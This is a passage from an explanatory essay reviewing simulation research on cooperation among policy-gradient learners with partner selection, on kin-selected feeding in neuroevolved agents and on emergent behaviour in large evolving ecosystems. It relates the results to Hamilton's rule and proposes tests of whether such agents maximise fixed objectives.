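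The simulation is also simpler than a real market. Its users have no loyalty to a product and can switch freely, and their assistants can't communicate or recognise one another. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risks, not as predictions.

### Learners that can leave their partners

When agents can leave bad partners, cooperative agents can end up together even if they first meet at random. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) works out when this makes cooperation spread. Each agent adjusts its probability of cooperating to increase its own total payoff. It does this with REINFORCE, the learning method from earlier sections, and not by copying other agents. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. After each round, two partners stay together if both cooperated;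 otherwise the learning agent gets a new partner at random.

Suppose half of the agents cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, and each learner plays two rounds. If a learner cooperates in the first round, its partner also cooperates half of the time, in which case they stay together. That partner probably belongs to the cooperative half, and will cooperate again with probability 0.82. If the partner defects, the learner gets a new one, which cooperates with probability 0.5. Overall, the learner's partner in the second round cooperates with probability 0.66, compared with 0.5 if the learner had defected in the first round.

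The difference, 0.16, is exactly the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, cooperating in the first round is therefore worth 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 in the second. Cooperating in both rounds costs 0.2, so the learner gains 0.28 on balance. In general, learning raises cooperation on average when

b × variance > 2c.

If all agents cooperated equally often, the variance would be zero. A partner's first action would then not help predict its second, and agents would gain nothing by staying with a cooperator. Since the variance of a probability is at most 1/4, b must be more than eight times c in the two-round case. Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement, that b be more than four times c. Longer episodes relax the condition because a good partnership can last for more rounds.

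The opposite rule, under which partners stay together only if both defected, works just as well over two rounds. It rewards cooperation by keeping defectors paired with each other. If partners always stay together or always separate, the average dynamics lead everyone to defect.

The condition is Hamilton's rule in another form. In the first round, partners meet at random and relatedness (r) is 0. In the second round of the example, an agent that always cooperates has a partner who cooperates with probability 0.66, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always defects, so r is 0.16. Relatedness equals the variance, which changes as the agents learn, so an objective that gave a fixed weight to the partner's payoff would soon have the wrong weight.

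An agent's own total payoff avoids this problem, because the agent's first action affects whom it meets next. In the average dynamics, if cooperation starts to rise, agents become more alike until the variance falls to 2c/b, or about 0.067 in the example. Cooperating and defecting are then equally good for every agent, so all of them are playing best replies, even though some cooperate much more than others.

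Actual learning is noisier. Russell and colleagues ran 30 simulations with 1,000 agents and five million episodes each, using b = 3 and c = 0.1. In the main simulations the initial variance was 0.05. Because b times the variance (0.15) was less than 2c (0.2), cooperation should at first have declined on average. Yet under both rules that favour cooperation, the population eventually split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors.

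The proposed explanation is that learning itself creates variance. Each update depends on a few random actions, so agents that start out alike drift apart, and a higher learning rate makes them drift further. Even a population in which every agent initially cooperated half the time could develop a cooperative cluster if the learning rate was high enough. Variance is still needed for cooperation to be advantageous, but the population doesn't have to start with it.

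The two clusters suggest that not every survivor maximises its own payoff. If half of the agents always cooperated and half always defected, the variance would be 0.25, and a defector could gain 0.55 per episode by always cooperating instead, but it might never learn this. An agent that cooperates one per cent of the time changes its behaviour, on average, more than 600 times as slowly as one that cooperates half of the time, because it so rarely tries cooperating. All of these agents learn from the same kind of reward, but some may have stopped learning long before they reached the best policy.

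Russell and colleagues found that their equations closely predicted the distribution of policies. They did not check whether each agent ended up with the policy that was best for it. This would be easy to check in a simulation by changing one agent's policy at the end and measuring its total payoff, keeping the other agents' policies fixed.

### Parents that feed their young

In the last two experiments, the researchers chose the payoffs and told agents or users to respond to them. Other researchers specify only how agents survive and reproduce. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) placed 2,000 agents with random neural networks in a 100-by-100 grid. Agents lost energy over time and gained it by eating plants. An agent with enough energy could produce one offspring, whose network was a slightly altered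 copy of the parent's. Agents did not learn during their lives, and no function scored their behaviour.

An agent could also give a neighbour as much energy as one plant provides. Feeding its offspring reduced a parent's own chances of surviving and reproducing, but a parent and its offspring had nearly identical networks, so their relatedness, r, was close to 1. Hamilton's rule then predicts that feeding will spread if it helps the offspring more than it harms the parent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied this benefit by making life harder for the young. In some simulations, infants got less energy than adults from the same plant, or often failed when they tried to move.

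They ran 20 simulations for each setting and estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing the life spans of infants that did and did not receive food. Where the benefit was larger, agents fed each other more, and they gave more of the food to their own offspring than chance encounters would explain. The link was clear, but differences in the estimated benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding.

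Agents could see which of their neighbours were their own offspring. When the researchers removed this ability, the link between benefit and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when offspring appeared at random places on the grid instead of next to their parents. So copies helped other copies mainly because they were born close together, and recognition mattered less.

These parents clearly do not maximise their own reproduction alone. Their own reproduction plus r times their offspring's is a more promising objective, but the experiment tested only one of its consequences, that feeding should increase with the benefit. The researchers did not measure the cost to the parent. Their estimate of the benefit may also be too high or too low, because infants that received food may have differed in other ways, such as how close they stayed to their parents. The researchers acknowledge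 that a full quantitative test of Hamilton's rule would need a continuous measure of how related any two agents are.

A stronger test would block some feeding attempts at random, then count the descendants of both parent and child for blocked and unblocked attempts. If agents maximise the objective, they should feed in the kinds of situation where feeding raises the weighted total, and not where it lowers it. The test would have to allow for what agents can perceive. These networks saw their surroundings but had no memory and no information about their own energy, so a parent close to starvation could not know that it should keep its food. At best, its behaviour could be right on average over all the parents that see the same surroundings.

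### Evolution without a stated goal

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach on a much larger scale. Their largest worlds had over a million squares, and populations exceeded 60,000 agents, each with its own small network. Agents needed water, energy and "biomass", a material they had to collect before they could reproduce. Offspring inherited their parent's network with random changes. Agents could also kill each other and eat what their victims were carrying.

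One simulated world was a beach next to an ocean. In a typical run, agents with no sense of direction wandered ashore, failed to find their way back to the water and died, leaving their biomass on the land. By 125,000 steps almost all the biomass was out of reach and the population was nearly extinct, and the last agent died around 185,000 steps. In another run, agents had a compass. Their population also shrank at first, but by about 150,000 steps some were walking inland to collect the biomass and returning to the water, and by 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach.

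When agents had a compass, this behaviour evolved in all four runs at every world size from 256 by 256 squares upwards. In smaller worlds it evolved less reliably, and populations were more likely to die out. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an account of the work from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that useful behaviours in small worlds sometimes disappeared, either through early accidents or because mutations that were harmful in the long run spread. Selection can therefore favour a mutation that later harms the whole population, much as it removed helpers from the prisoner's dilemma while everyone's payoff fell.

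In the ocean world, agents that could see the squares around them moved less and ate more than blind agents, and their populations were larger and steadier. In the larger worlds, the sighted agents also attacked less often, and about three quarters of their attacks killed. Bejjani and colleagues caution that the causes of the difference in attacks are hard to separate. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently when they crowded together.

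Of the four experiments, this one is the most like an ecosystem, because the designers fixed the physical rules but set no criterion of success. It is also the hardest to summarise with one objective. Saying that the agents maximise their number of surviving descendants would be uninformative unless we could calculate that number in advance for behaviour that has not yet evolved. A more informative candidate would be an objective that gives fixed weights to energy, water, biomass and health.

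As in the earlier games, changes in behaviour don't rule out such an objective. An agent with constant weights could avoid the land early on, when going inland was usually fatal, and seek it once enough agents had died there and others had evolved a way to return. The experiments measured what agents did and how long populations lasted, but didn't test whether one set of weights could account for the agents' choices.

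To test whether an agent maximises a fixed objective, researchers could estimate the objective's weights from the agent's choices in some worlds, then use them to predict its choices in worlds where, for example, water is scarcer or biomass is in different places. If each new world required new weights, the agent would be better described as a collection of habits. Researchers would need to test unrelated agents separately, because a population may include agents that live in different ways and have different weights.

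Another experiment could show whether selection had been moving the population up a single scale. Researchers could save networks from early, middle and late in a run and let each pair compete in identical worlds. If the middle networks displaced the early ones, the late networks displaced the middle ones, and the early networks displaced the late ones, no fixed score could account for all three results, even if each generation had been better than the one it replaced.
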